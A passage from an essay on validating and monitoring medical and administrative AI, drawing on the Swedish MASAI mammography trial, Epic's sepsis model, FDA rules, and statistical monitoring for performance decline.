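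Conditions also vary more for software than for drugs, because a pill contains the same chemical in every hospital, while a prediction depends on the local scanners, patients and record-keeping. Durán and Jongsma note that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, differed between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

Finally, patients may be owed reasons. Durán and Jongsma answer that a doctor should be able to explain the available treatments and their risks, but doesn't have to explain the algorithm that ranked them. In their view, software threatens a patient's autonomy when it offers her only one option, and being able to read the code would not lessen that threat. This is a reasonable answer for a patient choosing a treatment but a poor one for a woman whose benefit has stopped, because she needs to know the grounds for the decision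 to dispute it. Even a very accurate fraud score might give an agency no legal basis for stopping her payments.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for the reliability view comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

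*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial AI program called Transpara that gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or higher.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. These include cancers that screening missed. The table combines their results with those from the earlier paper and a count from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

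| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Sensitivity is the share of these cancers that screening found, so for the AI group it is 338 / (338 + 82), or 80.5%. With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, found 29% more cancers and recalled hardly any more healthy women.

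The fall in interval cancers is less certain. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer) reports a 12% reduction, but the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and they narrowly did.

It is also unclear how much the extra detection helped. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up in the following two years. Many of the others would presumably have been found at a later screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Some might never have caused harm, in which case the women had unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which is reassuring, but the next round of screening should provide more evidence.

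Here too, an average can hide weaker performance on some types of cancer. Radiologists using AI found 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, while those without it found 40. That difference could easily be chance, and even with more than 100,000 women, the trial was too small to tell.

### What the radiologists still did

MASAI tested radiologists using AI, so it doesn't show that the software can work alone. Every mammogram was read by at least one radiologist, and radiologists made every decision to recall a woman. They were told to recall women the program ranked in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Nearly all of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of screening experience.

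They also read each image before switching on the program's marks, though they could see the risk score from the start. This is close to the decide-first method that Kokje and colleagues tested for face matching. When the software failed to score an image, the hospital went back to standard reading.

The program gave no reasons for its scores, and its code is secret. Its marks showed radiologists where to look, which made its advice easier to check. The trial therefore supports trusting a system that does not explain its reasoning. It does not support doing so without accountability, because a named doctor was responsible for every reading.

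The trial used one version of one program, with mammography machines from one manufacturer, in a part of Sweden where radiologists recall few women. Studies elsewhere had similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings in Denmark, and that a German study of 463,094 women found rates of 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without it. But *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* cautions that such gains depend on the tool and on how clinics fit it into their work.

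Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Lund University that many Swedish regions have begun using AI and that there is "a rather low bar to get started", since they mainly have to connect the software to their existing systems. Britain is testing the technology first, and NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes a trial that will include nearly 700,000 women over three years and test whether most images need only one specialist. Testing first seems wise, because another medical AI system was just as easy to start using.

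### The Epic sepsis model

Epic sells the software that many American hospitals use for patient records. It added a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, so that staff could treat it early. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it:

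AUROC = P(score with sepsis > score without sepsis)

When researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in 2021, it scored 0.63, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip. The model set off alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a hospital unless it knows what the model was predicting, and when.

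Timing was the worse problem. In a later Michigan study, Kamran and colleagues looked only at predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUROC was 0.62, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*, and lower still for predictions made before the first signs of treatment. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that the model may have been picking up tests and treatments ordered by doctors who already suspected sepsis, which would partly account for its apparent accuracy.

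Other hospitals got very different results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found a value of 0.65, with wide variation between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83, the low end of which is slightly worse than chance.

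Epic has since released a second version, which seems much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. Performance still varied a lot between institutions, and most alerts were still false because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients develop sepsis, and a model catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 15% of the rest. It would produce 400 correct alerts and 1,425 false ones. The study advises each hospital to test the model on its own patients, but hospitals often don't.

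### Why only outcome data could show this

Suppose Epic's first model had given reasons with every alert, such as a fast pulse and low blood pressure. Even if the reasons were all true and a nurse found them sensible, she would have learned nothing from them about the two-thirds of sepsis patients who set off no alert, because the model would have given reasons only with alerts.

An officer responsible for the model would have been little better off. She could have read Epic's figures and listened to complaints about false alarms, but someone had to compare the model's scores with later diagnoses to learn how many patients it missed.

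If the model's explanations had often cited a blood test for infection, a thoughtful doctor might have wondered whether the model was copying her colleagues. Accountability could also have helped by giving the hospital a reason to commission a study before switching the model on, but neither explanations nor accountability could replace that study.

### Evidence for a stated use

Regulators try to get this evidence before a product goes on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a medical device by its intended use, so a company has to specify who will use the software, on which patients and for what. In 2018, the agency authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes without a specialist reading them. In a trial that enrolled 900 people at primary care clinics, the software correctly identified about 87% of those with the eye damage and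 about 90% of those without it. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the eye damage, and it did not establish how well the software would work for anyone else.

Most AI devices take an easier route, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The evidence is often a test on stored images, so FDA clearance usually doesn't mean a trial has shown that patients do better with the device.

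Under a 2016 law, certain programs that advise doctors don't count as medical devices, and so avoid FDA review, if the doctor can independently check the basis for each recommendation. An explanation thus takes the place of evidence that the software works, although experiments give little reason to expect that explanations will help doctors catch its errors. In January 2026, the FDA loosened its guidance, including for some programs that give only one recommendation. Hospitals had already used Epic's first sepsis model without FDA clearance.

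For drugs, the FDA proposed a similar principle in January 2025, in draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company first states the question and the model's exact role in answering it (the "context of use"). It then rates the risk based on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. Both the model's influence and the potential harm are high, so the company would need strong evidence. It would need less for a model that checks how full vials are if the factory also tests a sample from each batch. In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten joint principles for AI in drug development, which also call for a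 clear context of use.

A new use of a familiar technology needs new evidence. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports a trial of women whose mammograms looked clear but whom AI rated as high risk. Those who had an extra MRI scan were more than five times less likely to experience what the researchers call early detection failure. MASAI used its AI scores to decide how many radiologists should read an image, so it couldn't have established this benefit.

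### How monitoring detects decline

A system can pass its trial and get worse later when a hospital buys a new scanner, doctors start treating a disease earlier, or the developer updates the model. American law lets a company agree a plan with the FDA in advance that sets out which changes it will make and how it will test them, so it doesn't need fresh approval for each one.

Hospitals can watch for changes in a model's inputs and scores within days. These are only warnings, since a model can produce the usual mix of scores while giving them to the wrong patients. To detect a real decline, someone has to count errors. If a model normally misses a share p of cases, then among n confirmed cases a hospital should expect n × p misses, with a standard deviation of

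√(n × p × (1 − p))

A common rule is to investigate when the number of missed cases in a month is more than three standard deviations above normal. Suppose a model that normally misses 20% of cases starts missing 30%. A group of hospitals with 100 confirmed cases a month expects 20 misses and investigates if there are more than 32. It now has about a 29% chance of exceeding 32 each month, so it will notice the decline in three or four months on average. A single hospital with ten confirmed cases a month investigates at six misses. Its chance of reaching six is under 5% each month, so it will take nearly two years on average to notice. This is a strong reason for hospitals to pool their results.

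The count also depends on finding the cases the system missed. The MASAI trial could count interval cancers because it followed participants for two years and Sweden keeps a cancer registry. A hospital that tests only the patients its software flags will rarely learn about the ones the software missed. Correct alerts can also look false in the records, because a patient does not develop sepsis if the alert leads a doctor to prevent it.

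### Matching safeguards to failures

Monitoring can't protect the patient whose case is difficult today, but the system can decline to answer and refer her to a specialist, as IDx-DR does when a photograph is too poor to read. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and 60 of them are among the 200 cases it is least sure about. If specialists take those 200, the model makes 40 errors in the remaining 800, and its error rate falls from 10% to 5%. This works only if the model is usually less certain when it is wrong, which may not be true of a model that relies on the emergency-room scanner.

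Some harms will still occur despite these safeguards, and an independent body should then find out why. Air accident investigators work separately from the courts that assign blame, which makes it easier for people to be frank. Investigators of an AI failure would need access to the model and its records, and the power to obtain documents from everyone involved.

| Failure that remains | Safeguard | Main weakness |
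|---|---|---|
| The system does well on the developer's data but poorly on real patients | Outcome trials at several independent sites | Slow, and too small to reveal rare harms |
| It gets worse after release | Monitoring of confirmed outcomes, pooled across sites | Late when outcomes take years to appear |
| It is unreliable on a particular case | Declining uncertain cases and passing them to a specialist | Misses confident errors |
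| Harm has an unknown cause, or the operator has reasons to hide it | Independent investigation with access to records | Someone has to notice the harm first |
| People use it for a task that nobody has tested, or one where nobody can check the results | Restricting it to uses with evidence behind them | Needs someone to enforce the limits |

A benefits agency could use most of these safeguards too, though it has no test like a biopsy to reveal the right answer. Experienced officials could decide a random sample of claims without seeing the software's score, and the agency could then compare the results. Because the sample would include people the software hadn't flagged, it would reveal missed errors and avoid the loop that Amnesty International described in the Dutch system. In Australia, a few hundred such checks against real payslips would have exposed Robodebt's false debts within weeks.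 The Australian agency would still have needed a lawyer to tell it that the method was illegal, and a rule requiring someone to act on that advice.
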